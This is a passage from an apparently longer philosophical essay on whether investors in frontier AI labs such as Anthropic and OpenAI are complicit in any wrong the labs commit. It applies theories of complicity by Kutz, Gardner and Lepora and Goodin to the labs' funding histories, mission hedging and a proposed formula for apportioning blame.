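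Profit-seekers are common among Anthropic's later investors. The venture firm Point Nine acquired Anthropic shares in 2026, after Anthropic bought a company in which Point Nine had invested. The firm explains in *Why We Invested in Anthropic* that two facts made the decision easier: Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and software developers were switching to its models in large numbers. An investor with only reasons of this kind resembles the employee who works for her salary. The investor doesn't care about the lab's mission, but she is counting on the lab to build and sell products, and she pays for it to do so. Kutz can count her as a participant even if she wants only money.

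The saboteur is harder to classify. Suppose he buys shares for their votes, which he plans to use to slow the lab down. He is like a man who joins a gang of burglars to tip off the police. Neither man is trying to do his part in the group's project, so on Kutz's theory neither is a participant. Yet the saboteur's $10 million buys as many chips as the believer's, and if his plan fails, he will have helped the lab just as much.

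Kutz's theory excuses people who are working against the group, but not people who merely wish it ill while doing what it asks of them. A shipping clerk who secretly hopes the landmine company will go bankrupt still ships the mines. Similarly, an investor who buys new shares, keeps quiet and hopes the lab will fail, with no plan to act against it, is doing exactly what the lab needs its investors to do.

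### Kutz's own verdict on shareholders

In a passage that Smith quotes, Kutz writes that shareholders have "done nothing wrong by purchasing stock" and are not blameworthy. But he thinks they have a duty to repair, so if a company causes an accident and can't pay for all the damage, its shareholders should make up the difference in proportion to their shares.

Under the rule of limited liability, shareholders don't owe the debts of their companies. Suppose a chemical plant leaks and does $10 billion of damage, and its owner, a company with many shareholders, can pay only $4 billion. Without the rule, the shareholders would owe the remaining $6 billion between them, and someone with 2% of the shares would have to pay $120 million, even if she had bought them for much less. Verstein, in *Incorporating Responsibility*, thinks both critics and defenders of the rule are clearly right. Critics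 say it encourages companies to ignore the harm they do and leaves deserving victims without payment, while defenders say that without it people would risk their life savings by buying a single share.

Kutz's proposal would make sense for a moderately bad AI accident. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, the victims could claim against the lab and then against its shareholders. But extinction would leave no claimants. The proposal would also fail in some lesser catastrophes, because they could do far more damage than all the shareholders could pay for, or destroy the courts and banks needed to move the money.

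This affects investors before any harm happens. A shareholder who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prefer a careful company. If she makes a list of possible accidents and works out what each would cost her in claims, the bill rises with the damage up to a point and then falls to zero for the worst entry. She would have a financial reason to worry about a leaking plant and no such reason to worry about human extinction. (She would die too, of course, but so would everyone who had never bought a share.)

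If the wrong lies in exposing people to the risk, the position is a little better, because those people are alive now and a lab could in principle compensate them. But there is no settled estimate of what that would cost, and most of them have never agreed to accept the risk in return for payment.

Under Kutz's verdict, shareholders are not to blame for the worst harms and have no way to repair them. They still have some responsibility, though. His reason for withholding blame fits someone who buys shares in an ordinary company that later has an accident, but not someone who knowingly buys new shares in a company whose normal business wrongs people. If frontier development is wrong, investors in a lab are in the second position, and their main duty is to stop helping.

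### Whether shareholders participate in the company

Smith accepts Kutz's theory but thinks he misapplies it to shareholders. In her view, most shareholders participate in the stock market rather than in any particular company.

Smith begins with how people come to own shares. Someone who invests in an index fund can't leave out a company she dislikes, because the fund buys every share on a list. Someone with a workplace pension may not be able to find out which companies it holds. Even people who choose their own shares often pay little attention to a company's plans, since some buy to spread their risks and others trade on patterns in prices. Smith guesses that fewer than a quarter of investors try to evaluate a company's plans, and she thinks the rest can't be said to be doing their part in its projects.

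Smith also denies that owning shares is enough by itself. She argues that shareholders own shares, while the company legally owns itself. Its directors must act for the whole company, not just for shareholders. In the United States, directors don't always have to do what shareholders vote for, and few shareholders vote. Most shareholders also don't give the company any money.

She concludes that shareholders aren't accountable for what a particular company does, only for what they gain from wrongdoing. After the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, people who had profited from shares in reckless banks should have compensated taxpayers, but only up to the amount of their gains.

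Smith is persuasive about the person with a workplace pension, who may not know she is an investor. Her argument from motives is weaker. She grants that an employee who cares only about her salary participates in the company, so she can't excuse an investor merely because he cares only about his returns. Unlike the employee, an investor who buys an old share from a stranger does none of the company's work. But that difference is about contribution rather than motive, and it doesn't excuse an investor who buys new shares.

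Smith's own proposal also relies on something other than Kutz's theory. The shared goal of a stock market, as she describes it, is to let people buy and sell shares easily. There is nothing wrong with that goal, so pursuing it doesn't make anyone complicit in a bank's recklessness. If shareholders owe the victims their gains, it must be because they benefited, which is a separate ground of responsibility from complicity.

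None of this helps Tallinn and Moskovitz much. Anthropic was a private company with a handful of investors. They chose it specifically, their money went to the company, and Tallinn at least had thought hard about what it might do. Before he invested, he was uneasy about appearing to approve of it, and around that time he discussed this with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent opponents of the race to build advanced AI. An investor like this participates in what the company does, if any shareholder does.

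### When knowledge takes the place of a shared aim

Kutz doesn't think motorists are complicit in climate change. They know about it, but they don't burn petrol as their part in a joint project of warming the planet. The philosopher Brian Lawson thinks this excuses too many people. He would change the Complicity Principle so that people are accountable when they *knowingly contribute* to a harmful outcome of what they and others do, whether or not anybody aims at that outcome.

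Under Lawson's version, the saboteur is accountable if he knows that his money will help the lab do something harmful. A shareholder is likewise accountable if she knows that her purchase of new shares contributes to a harmful outcome, regardless of whether she participates in the company or the market. This is close to Lepora and Goodin's view.

This account of complicity may include nearly everyone. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot also gives the lab money and may have heard about the dangers. Lawson accepts that minor contributors are accountable but thinks their share can be very small. He thinks the degree depends first on the kind of role a person has, especially how far it commits her to treating the harmful outcome as worth achieving, and only then on how much she causes. A motorist who drives because there is no bus may be fully justified, although she still contributes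 to the harm.

Lawson's method works better for motorists and shipping clerks than for investors. The saboteur's role doesn't commit him to the lab's success, so under Lawson's test he seems to bear only a small share of responsibility, even though he handed over $10 million. An investor's role is mostly to supply money, so it would be strange to treat the amount as secondary. Lawson is probably right that knowledge can make someone complicit in a wrong, but deciding how complicit she is requires looking at the effects of her money.

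### Whether a participant must make a difference

Some philosophers think Kutz was wrong to drop causation as a requirement for complicity. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices make a difference to the world just as principal wrongdoers do, but they make it through the principal. Someone who hires a killer doesn't kill anyone himself, but he causes the killer to do so. On Gardner's view, a man who tries to assist a burglary but has no effect on it may have done something wrong, but he is not complicit in the burglary.

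Gardner still has to explain the accomplice whose help wasn't needed. He considers an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer has to justify his own sales, even if he is right that the same number of weapons would have been sold without him. He can cite the sales he kept his competitors from making only if he made his own in order to prevent theirs, which a dealer who is in it for the money can't claim.

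Tallinn's remark that venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway sounds like the arms dealer's defence, and by itself it fails for the same reason. But he might have a better version. If he invested partly to give the founders backers who would put less pressure on them to make a profit, then the prospect of venture firms funding Anthropic was part of his reason for investing. He has said that the founders wanted to limit the profit motive's influence, but he hasn't clearly said that this was why he invested.

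Other critics think that Kutz moves too quickly from "it would have happened anyway" to "he didn't cause it". The airmen over Dresden were like the voters in Katz's example, whose motion had a vote to spare. Their bombs set the buildings alight, even if other bombs would have done so a minute later. These critics also ask how we can decide who the wrongdoers are when there is no organisation or shared plan, as with motorists and the climate. It is unclear what connects motorists to the harm if not that they cause some of it.

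Kutz has replied with cases in which help has no effect and yet the helper seems complicit. In New Zealand, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. Without telling them, he went to stand guard outside the store so he could warn them if the police came. He arrived after the burglary was over, and the court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. If he had arrived in time and watched an empty street for ten minutes, the burglary would have gone exactly as it did without him, but he would still have been an accomplice. Kutz concludes that causation matters in a more general way, because standing guard is the type of act that often helps burglars, and that is a good reason to hold people responsible for it even when it doesn't help.

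Gardner would presumably say that Larkin only attempted to help. That is consistent, but I think most people would find it a surprising description of a lookout. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues more radically that the law should abolish accomplice liability.

The standby cases have an equivalent in finance. Anthropic had spent little of what it raised before its public offering, so an investor in one of its last private rounds might say that her money had paid for nothing yet, much as a lookout might say that the street stayed empty. Her excuse is weak even if Gardner is right, because a company with a large reserve can sign contracts for computing power that a poorer one couldn't. The dispute hardly matters for the investors of 2021. Anthropic raised their $124 million to pay for research, and on either view they contributed to that research if it spent the money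 as planned. The dispute matters more for people who buy existing shares, since Kutz could regard them as participants, while Gardner would want to know what their purchase did.

Tallinn concedes that there is a fair criticism of his investment that doesn't depend on what it changed. It comes from functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. One wealthy donor who stays out of AI may achieve nothing, but the result might be different if every donor with his worries stayed out. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, answered that he doesn't use this theory to make such decisions. He thinks people's motives and beliefs differ so much that hardly anyone's choice is tied to anyone else's in the way the theory requires. Kutz's theory avoids this difficulty because it holds an investor accountable for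 what he joined, not for what people like him might have prevented.

### Mission hedging

Two of Tallinn's three reasons together make up a strategy called mission hedging. A donor who wants to fight a danger buys shares that gain most when the danger grows, so that she has the most to give when it is most needed. A donor worried about climate change might buy oil shares, and one worried about AI might buy shares in an AI lab.

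Suppose a donor must choose between ordinary shares and AI shares, and thinks slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. Spending $1 million on safety grants does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast, because there is then more to protect people from. Both investments will be worth $150 million on average when she gives the money away.

| Investment | Value if progress is slow | Value if progress is fast | Expected units of good |
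|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $150 million | $150 million | 300 |
| AI shares | $50 million | $250 million | 400 |

With ordinary shares, she does 150 units of good in the slow future and 450 in the fast one, for an average of 300. With AI shares, she does 50 and 750, for an average of 400. She expects to do a third more good without expecting to earn more. The AI shares would be worth buying even if they paid somewhat less on average.

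The calculation depends on the donor being able to sell her AI shares. Tallinn admits that his policy doesn't work well if AI advances very quickly, since shares in a private company can be hard to turn into cash. If, in the fast future, she could sell only a fifth of her shares in time, she would have $50 million to give instead of $250 million, and her expected good would fall to 100 units. Anthropic's shares began trading on an exchange only in November 2026, more than five years after its first funding round.

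It also assumes that buying the shares doesn't make the fast future more likely. If the fast future is worse than the slow one by 10,000 units of harm, and her investment raised the chance of it by a little more than one percentage point, that would cancel everything she gained by hedging. No single investor is likely to have that much influence. But 10,000 units may be far too low if the fast future could end in extinction. If the true figure is a million, an increase of about a hundredth of a percentage point is enough.

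A hedger can avoid most of this problem by buying existing shares, but Tallinn and Moskovitz bought new ones. Early investors can make enormous returns, which is good for a hedge, but they do so by funding the company when it has few other sources of money.

Dai isn't confident that each million dollars in grants would do some good, as the example assumes. If grants are as likely to backfire as to help, having 350 times as much to give is no reason to invest. Tallinn shares this worry and says that people often discuss it when deciding on grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives away some of his money. He evidently thinks the grants are good enough on average to justify the investment.

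### Whether giving away the profits removes complicity

Suppose the burglar's backer gives her share of the loot to a children's hospital. Perhaps she is a better person than a backer who buys a yacht, but she still paid for the crowbar, and the householder still lost his silver. If he asks for it back, she can't reply that it went to a good cause. Her gift doesn't change her part in the burglary, although it may count in her favour when we judge what she did overall.

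When an investor in an AI lab also gives to AI safety, the gift may protect the same people whom the investment endangers. If her investment adds one unit to the risk that everybody faces and she then pays for research that removes two, the public is safer than if she had done neither. She resembles an airline passenger who pays to remove twice as much carbon dioxide as her seat produced. Many people would say that such a passenger has wronged no one.

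This seems right about her own effect on the risk, but complicity concerns the wrong that the lab commits. If the lab exposes people to an unjustified danger, it still does so after she donates, and still partly with her money. The donation can help justify her decision to invest. On Lepora and Goodin's view, it may outweigh her contribution but doesn't erase it.

Gardner would describe the case differently. He thinks we sometimes have to decide whether a person was justified before we can call her an accomplice, so an investor with a good enough justification might not be complicit at all. This is partly a disagreement about words. But an investor who is complicit with a good excuse still has some reason to press the lab to change, to sell if it won't, and to help anyone it hurts. If we say she was never complicit, it is harder to explain why she, more than anyone else, should do these things.

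Anthropic had its first investors' money in 2021, while an investor's donations may come years later, if she can sell her shares and hasn't changed her mind. A sincere plan to give the money away can make her less blameworthy for investing, even if she dies before carrying it out, but the plan can't make anyone safer until she donates.

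## OpenAI's backers and degrees of contribution

We can use Kutz's theory to show that an investor took part in what a company does, but not to determine how much of the blame is hers, which is most of what we want to know about OpenAI's backers. Over eleven years, they have put in anything from a few million dollars to more than $60 billion. Some gave when OpenAI was a small research group, others when it was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and some bought large stakes without giving the company any money. If critics are right that OpenAI exposes people to an unjustified risk, it would be strange to blame all these backers equally.

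Lepora and Goodin try to explain what makes one contribution worse than another. Their framework grew out of humanitarian work (Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières), but most of it applies to financing with little adjustment.

### Where OpenAI's money came from

When OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit in December 2015, they said that donors including Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had pledged $1 billion. The nonprofit received far less. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, promised $30 million in 2017. The donors acquired no claim on profits, and their gifts come to less than 0.1% of what OpenAI has raised since.

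In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. By 2023 Microsoft had promised a total of about $13 billion. Investors at this stage accepted a cap on their returns, set at 100 times their money for the first investors, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the company. Microsoft also supplied cloud computing and for some months had a non-voting observer on the board. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, counts at least four rounds in which Microsoft invested before the latest one.

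OpenAI's funding rounds then grew quickly. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists rounds of $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion, and $122 billion in March 2026 at $852 billion.

SoftBank supplied most of the 2025 round. It agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It could have cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished reorganising by the end of the year, but OpenAI finished in time. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and the other $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

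Two months later SoftBank promised $30 billion more, in three equal payments. It made the first on 1 April 2026 with $10 billion borrowed that day under a bridge facility, a short-term loan that covers a gap until longer-term money arrives (SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026)). The second payment followed on 1 July. SoftBank funded the third, on 1 October, with bonds it had sold in September, and had repaid the bridge loan by then, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's results.

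Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion in the same round depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. By October Amazon had paid in full, although OpenAI was still private. Another $3 billion came from wealthy individuals, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026).

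The latest round has been harder to fill. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI wanted $20 billion, was still about $5 billion short in mid-November, and extended the round at the beginning of December.

In October 2025, investors including SoftBank bought $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI's staff, at a valuation of $500 billion. They are a different kind of backer from the investors who put the same sum of new money into the company a year earlier. The two purchases would look much alike in an investor's accounts, but only the 2024 one gave OpenAI money to spend.

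### Which backers are complicit at all

Lepora and Goodin call a backer who takes part in the burglary she finances a *co-principal*, because her act is part of the wrong itself. On their view, the lookout and the getaway driver are also co-principals if they have joined the gang and adopted its plan as their own. In a later summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin write that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome, rather than a share of it.

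A *complicit contributor* does something that helps, or might help, a wrongdoer but isn't part of the wrong itself. Lepora and Goodin call her a collaborator if she goes along with the wrongdoer's plan. If she merely knew, or should have known, that she was helping, they call her contribution "complicity simpliciter", or plain complicity.

*Non-contributors* may still be uncomfortably close to the wrong. They may tacitly assent to it, forgive it afterwards, keep company with the wrongdoer or live next door. None of this is complicity unless it has some effect, but it easily can. In an example from *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the framework, a witness's silence becomes a contribution when criminals who know that the witness won't report them go on to commit another crime.

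As suppliers of capital, OpenAI's donors, Microsoft and SoftBank are all contributors rather than principals, because paying for a training run is different from carrying one out. Musk and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, pledged money and also helped to found the organisation, so they might be contributors in one role and co-principals in the other. A columnist who admires OpenAI is not a contributor unless her columns bring it money or staff. People who buy employees' shares are a borderline case, because their purchase helps OpenAI only if it has some further effect, such as encouraging other employees to stay.

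A contributor also has to be responsible for her contribution. Lepora and Goodin's chapter *Assessing Acts of Complicity* sets three conditions: she must act voluntarily, know that she is contributing, and know that what she is contributing to is wrong. If she completely fails any one of them, she isn't to blame at all, however much she contributed.

Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge, and Lepora and Goodin define such ignorance as not knowing what one *could and should* have known. A person could have known anything she had some way of finding out, and should have known whatever part of that was worth her time and effort to find out.

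In 2015 nobody could have found out that OpenAI, then a small nonprofit that promised to share its research and to be free of the need to make money, would be selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion eleven years later. The donors knew that AI might be dangerous, since that was partly why OpenAI existed, but they had little reason to think they were contributing to the danger. SoftBank did have reason to think so, because Altman signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, almost two years before SoftBank promised its first $30 billion. SoftBank certainly knew what it was paying for, but it is less clear whether it knew, or should have known, that the work was wrong, because experts disagree about that.

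### What makes a contribution larger

Once a backer has passed this threshold, Lepora and Goodin grade what she did. Their chapter *Grading Engagement with Wrongdoing* begins with whether the wrong could have happened without her.

A contribution is *definitely essential* if it is necessary in every likely way the wrong could happen, and *potentially essential* if it is necessary in some of them. Suppose four marksmen fire at a prisoner and all four bullets hit his heart at once. If any one of them had not fired, the prisoner would still have died. Yet each of them might have been the only one whose gun didn't jam, so each shot was potentially essential. An investor who says that somebody else would have put up the money still made a potentially essential contribution if there was some real chance that nobody else would have.

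*Centrality* is the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose that in 2019 OpenAI had a 25% chance of building dangerous models with Microsoft's money, a 15% chance of building them with another technology company's money, a 10% chance of building them with venture capital, and a 50% chance of never building them. The total probability of the wrong is then 50%. Microsoft's money is necessary for half of that, so its centrality is 0.5.

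How central Microsoft's money was depends on how we describe the wrong. It was central if the wrong is that OpenAI exposed people to a risk, but much less central if the wrong is that anyone did. Google already owned DeepMind, another leading AI laboratory, so humanity might well have faced dangerous AI even if OpenAI had closed in 2019. But a burglar's backer can't escape blame by pointing out that the town has other burglars. Likewise, a complaint against OpenAI's investors is about what OpenAI does, so the first description applies, though the investors will naturally prefer the second.

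Investors in OpenAI's latest round are harder to replace than Anthropic's, but OpenAI can probably do without them. Funds ordered four times as much Anthropic stock as was available, so any one of them could say that another investor would have taken its place. OpenAI's investors can't say this, because OpenAI has had to extend the round. Still, a company that raised $122 billion in the spring won't stop training models because it is a few billion short in December.

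*Proximity* is a matter of how many choices and accidents still lie between the contribution and the wrong. A gift in 2016 paid for researchers who had yet to decide what to work on. For it to contribute to anything like today's OpenAI, the nonprofit had to set up a company, an investor like Microsoft had to fund that company, and the researchers had to bet on very large language models. If each of these had an even chance, the donor had one chance in eight of contributing to what followed. SoftBank's payments in 2026 depended on far fewer such steps, because OpenAI was already training frontier models and named computing power as one of the three things it needed the round for. The banks that lent SoftBank the money for its April payment are one choice further removed than SoftBank.

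### When an investor can still change her mind

Lepora and Goodin count a contribution as worse if nobody can undo it. They note that an irreversible act can lock in the steps that follow, so it may have a strong influence even from far away.

Funders can withdraw their help later than most other helpers can. Someone who gives a killer a gun may never get it back, but someone who pays in instalments can stop before the last one. SoftBank promised OpenAI $30 billion in three equal payments, made on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. It could still have withheld $20 billion after the first payment and $10 billion after the second, but it has had nothing left to withhold since the third.

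An investor's payment to OpenAI does no harm while it sits in the bank. OpenAI could return the money, or keep it until it knows how to make its models safe. It can still cancel an order for chips, perhaps at a cost. Once it spends the money on training, it can't get back the electricity, and although it could delete the finished model, its researchers would still know how to build another. An investor who wants to be able to change her mind should therefore care less about the date of her payment than about the date of the training run it pays for.

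Staged payments are less reversible than they look, for two reasons. First, the investor may have no right to stop paying. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes its agreement as definitive and subject to customary closing conditions, which don't usually let an investor withdraw over new safety concerns. Second, the company may commit the money before it arrives. By July 2026 OpenAI had promised more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, according to a report by The Information that Deutscher cites. A company makes promises of that size because it expects investors to keep paying, so part of a future payment may effectively be spent already.

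A cautious investor would do better to tie each payment to a safety test. None of the conditions we know about did this. SoftBank could have paid less if OpenAI had failed to reorganise, and Amazon could have withheld most of its money until OpenAI went public or reached an agreed milestone. Both conditions gave OpenAI a reason to become more attractive to investors, and Amazon's may also have given it a reason to make faster progress.

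### Timing, planning and responsiveness

A contribution can come before, during or after a wrong. Help that comes afterwards usually can't cause the wrong, but it can help a practice continue. For example, a government that pardons a torturer gives future torturers less to fear. OpenAI trains one model after another, so somebody who bought an employee's shares in 2025 can't treat the purchase as a reward for finished work. Other employees could see that they would one day be able to sell their own shares, and may have stayed for that reason.

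Lepora and Goodin also distinguish people who make a plan from people who accept a plan made by others. A scientist who helps decide that a country should build a nuclear bomb and one who is paid to do technical work on it to someone else's specification are both complicit, but the first plays a larger role. Most of OpenAI's donors accepted the plan they were given. SoftBank mostly did too, but by reserving the right to halve its investment, it put some pressure on OpenAI to change its legal structure. This was a small part in the planning, and it concerned who would own the company rather than how it would train its models.

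*Responsiveness* is about what someone does when circumstances change. Someone who has adopted a plan watches what the others are doing and adjusts her own part to make it work, while someone who merely accepts the plan does only her part, even when she can see that the plan is failing. Borrowing $10 billion to pay on the agreed day only met the terms of the agreement. Committing another $30 billion two months after finishing the first $30 billion looks more like adopting the plan, as does Microsoft's participation in round after round. In their summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin also mention how often someone contributes, which again counts against both investors.

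The table grades the four kinds of backer on the assumption that OpenAI's frontier work is wrong. The grades are rough and open to argument.

| Dimension | Donors from 2015 | Microsoft from 2019 | SoftBank in 2025 and 2026 | Buyers of employees' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | High as a group, low for most single donors | High in 2019, lower in later rounds | Moderate, since other large investors were interested | Very low |
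| Proximity | Remote | Remote in 2019, closer by 2023 | Close | Remote, working only through staff |
| Reversibility | Money long spent, but OpenAI could still have changed course | Mostly irreversible | Partly reversible until the last payment | Easy to resell, which returns nothing to or from OpenAI |
| Timing | Before frontier work began | Before and during | During | During |
| Role in planning | High for founders who gave, low for the rest | Some, through the terms of its investment | Little | None |
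| Responsiveness | Low for most | High | Fairly high | Very low |

Microsoft ranks worst overall, although SoftBank has invested several times as much money. Microsoft invested its first billion when OpenAI had few other ways to raise that much, and it kept investing as the models grew more powerful. A reader who thinks proximity matters more than centrality could reasonably rank SoftBank as worse.

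### The formula

In *Assessing Acts of Complicity*, blame for complicity is a function of four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function out:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

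Responsibility is a factor in both halves of the formula, so someone with none gets no blame, even if she secretly hoped the wrong would succeed. A contributor who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose avoids only the blame from the second half. Under the formula, then, sharing that purpose makes complicity worse but isn't necessary for it. Lepora and Goodin call the result *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame so far as the contribution goes, before considering any good it did.

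Badness is a property of the wrongful act, so the person who does the worse act isn't always more to blame. Suppose Jim shoots a woman because Sam has threatened to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim's act is worse than Sam's because he fired the shot, but Sam is more to blame because only Jim has an excuse. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers might have an excuse that its investors lack, and that excuse would not reduce the investors' blame.

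An imaginary early investor acts freely and knows what her money will pay for, but has some grounds for doubting that the work is wrong, so her responsibility is 0.8 out of 1. If the badness is 10, her contribution 0.5 and her shared purpose 2, the first half of the formula gives 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4 and the second gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, for a total of 5.6. Someone who buys an employee's shares with the same knowledge, a contribution of 0.02 and no shared purpose gets 0.8 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.16, which makes the early investor 35 times as blameworthy.

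It isn't obvious what would count as a shared purpose of 2 here, because the formula counts only *wrongful* purposes. When SoftBank finished investing its first $30 billion, its founder, Masayoshi Son, said it was "deeply aligned" with OpenAI's vision of AI that benefits all of humanity (Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank lifts OpenAI stake to 11% with US$41bil investment* (2025)), but benefiting humanity isn't a wrongful purpose. If OpenAI does wrong, it does so by taking too large a risk in pursuit of a good end, and its backers can share that end without adding to their blame. An investor who knew of a serious danger and still wanted OpenAI to reach its goal first would be a better candidate for a 2. For most investors in AI, the second half of the formula is probably close to zero, so nearly all their blame has to come from the first half.

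### Problems with putting numbers on blame

Badness and shared purpose have no natural units, and the choice of units affects how people compare with one another. Below, we compare the same two investors, scoring the same wrong on different scales.

| Badness | Early investor | Buyer of an employee's shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.016 | 125 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.16 | 35 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 1.6 | 26 |

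The ratio changes because the first half of the formula grows with badness and the second does not. The order of blame can change too. Suppose two backers are both fully responsible. The first has a contribution of 0.5 and no shared purpose, and the second has a contribution of 0.1 and a shared purpose of 3. If the badness is 10, the first is more to blame, by 5 to 4. If it is 5, the second is, by 3.5 to 2.5. Examining what they did more closely would not settle which of them is really worse.

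Hugo Slim, a specialist in humanitarian ethics, makes a milder complaint in an admiring review of Lepora and Goodin. He notes their "penchant for formulas" and finds the final framework "a bit clunky", though he expects it to help people think through their options. According to the publisher's description of the book, Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", a rule of thumb for making choices. Even without exact units, it can prompt an investor who has thought only about the size of her cheque to ask about proximity too. But anyone who uses it this way should ignore the decimal places and distrust any ranking that depends on them.

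Another difficulty is that a contribution can rank high on one dimension and low on another. Early money is often both the most essential and the most remote. Without the donors, OpenAI might not have existed for Microsoft to invest in, but when they gave, every important decision still lay ahead. Lepora and Goodin say that the factors may interact, but they give no general rule for weighing one against another.

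Their longest example suggests how they might do it. *Organizational Complicity*, their chapter on the Rwandan refugee camps, covers the years after the 1994 genocide, when its perpetrators used civilians in the camps as a human shield and diverted aid to their own forces. Many organisations helped them without wanting to. The agencies that gave out food and water during a cholera epidemic made at most a potentially essential contribution, and only if the militias needed the supplies they diverted. The definitely essential step came earlier, when those who set up the camps failed to separate the militias from the civilians. Though early and remote, that failure weighed heavily because it closed off the alternatives. Once people had settled, it was practically impossible to separate them, and anyone granted refugee status kept it.

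OpenAI's first donors left the nonprofit with almost every choice open. When their money ran out, it could have stayed small, published its research or shut down. Microsoft's investment in 2019 left fewer choices because OpenAI then had an investor that expected a return, although the nonprofit still controlled the company. This is a reason to rank the donors' contribution below Microsoft's, even if OpenAI could not have existed without them.

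Judging donors by both centrality and remoteness also risks counting the same uncertainty twice. Lepora and Goodin think remote contributions matter less because they are less certain to lead to the wrong, but centrality already involves probabilities. If a donor's contribution is rated less central because many outcomes were still possible, it seems unfair to discount it again for being remote.

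### When the possible harm is enormous

The formula gives its strangest results when the harm is human extinction. If one death counts as one unit of badness, extinction counts as about 8 billion. Leaving shared purpose aside, a fully responsible accomplice whose help was essential to a single murder scores 1. A woman who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT spends $240 a year, about one part in 200 million of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at $50 billion a year in the autumn of 2026 according to a Financial Times report that Deutscher cites. If that fraction is her contribution and her responsibility is 0.8, her blame comes to about 31, which apparently makes her as bad as an essential accomplice to 31 murders.

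This can't be right, partly because extinction hasn't happened and may never happen. If its probability is 1%, we should perhaps multiply the badness by 0.01, which lowers her score to about 0.3. Lepora and Goodin have good reason to accept some such discount, since they judge contributions by what a person could reasonably expect when she acted, not by how things turned out. They returned to the difference between judging in advance and in hindsight in a 2016 reply to the commentators Peter French and Steven Ratner (Lepora and Goodin).

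However, their measure of centrality doesn't supply the discount. It counts only the routes on which the wrong happens, so the overall chance of the wrong doesn't affect it. In the example of Microsoft in 2019, the centrality would still be 0.5 if all the probabilities were a thousand times smaller. Any discount would have to come through the badness.

Even 0.3 equates a chatbot subscription with nearly a third of a murder, which seems high. Extinction may be much less likely than 1%, or a customer's share of revenue may greatly overstate her contribution, since OpenAI would make the same plans without her. It is harder to argue that an investor who put in $30 billion made a negligible contribution. The formula is more useful for comparing a subscriber with SoftBank than for measuring how guilty either of them is.

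### Whether refusing is always better

Slim expects some readers to find this graded approach to complicity too liberal or too concerned with consequences, and many to want to refuse any involvement with certain regimes or industries. He also notes that the threshold for complicity is low. A low threshold serves Lepora and Goodin's aim of getting people to notice that they have a case to answer long before they become partners in a wrong, but it also makes "complicit" a much weaker accusation. The word applies both to a 2017 donor who should have known better and to SoftBank, so we learn little about either from the word alone.

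The philosopher Henry Shue agrees with Lepora and Goodin that it can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose (*Complicity and torture* (2017)). He disagrees with them about a doctor whose patient is being tortured. Lepora and Goodin had argued that the doctor should treat a patient who asks for it, even if this helps the torturers continue. Shue pointed out that torture can destroy the patient's capacity to decide anything. Lepora and Goodin accepted this but replied that it doesn't solve the doctor's problem. If she refuses, she abandons him, and if she tells him that he isn't fit to decide, she may reinforce the torturers' message that he is helpless, so her refusal could itself contribute to the torture.

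Withholding money can have effects of this kind too. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and stopped making large donations. A year later, OpenAI had a for-profit company and a billion dollars from Microsoft. We can't know what OpenAI would have done if he had kept giving, and he may not have been able to give enough to make a difference. But a backer who leaves a venture because she fears the consequences of funding it should ask who is likely to replace her and what they will want in return.

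## Norway's state fund and chains of intermediaries

Microsoft and SoftBank chose to invest in OpenAI, but most people with a financial stake in frontier AI never made such a choice. Their pension fund or their country's state fund bought shares in a technology company that later bought shares in a lab. Norway is a useful case for examining what these people are responsible for, because it has the world's largest state investment fund and for two decades had public rules for avoiding complicity. In November 2025 its parliament suspended those rules, largely to protect holdings in companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google.

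### Who decides what the fund owns

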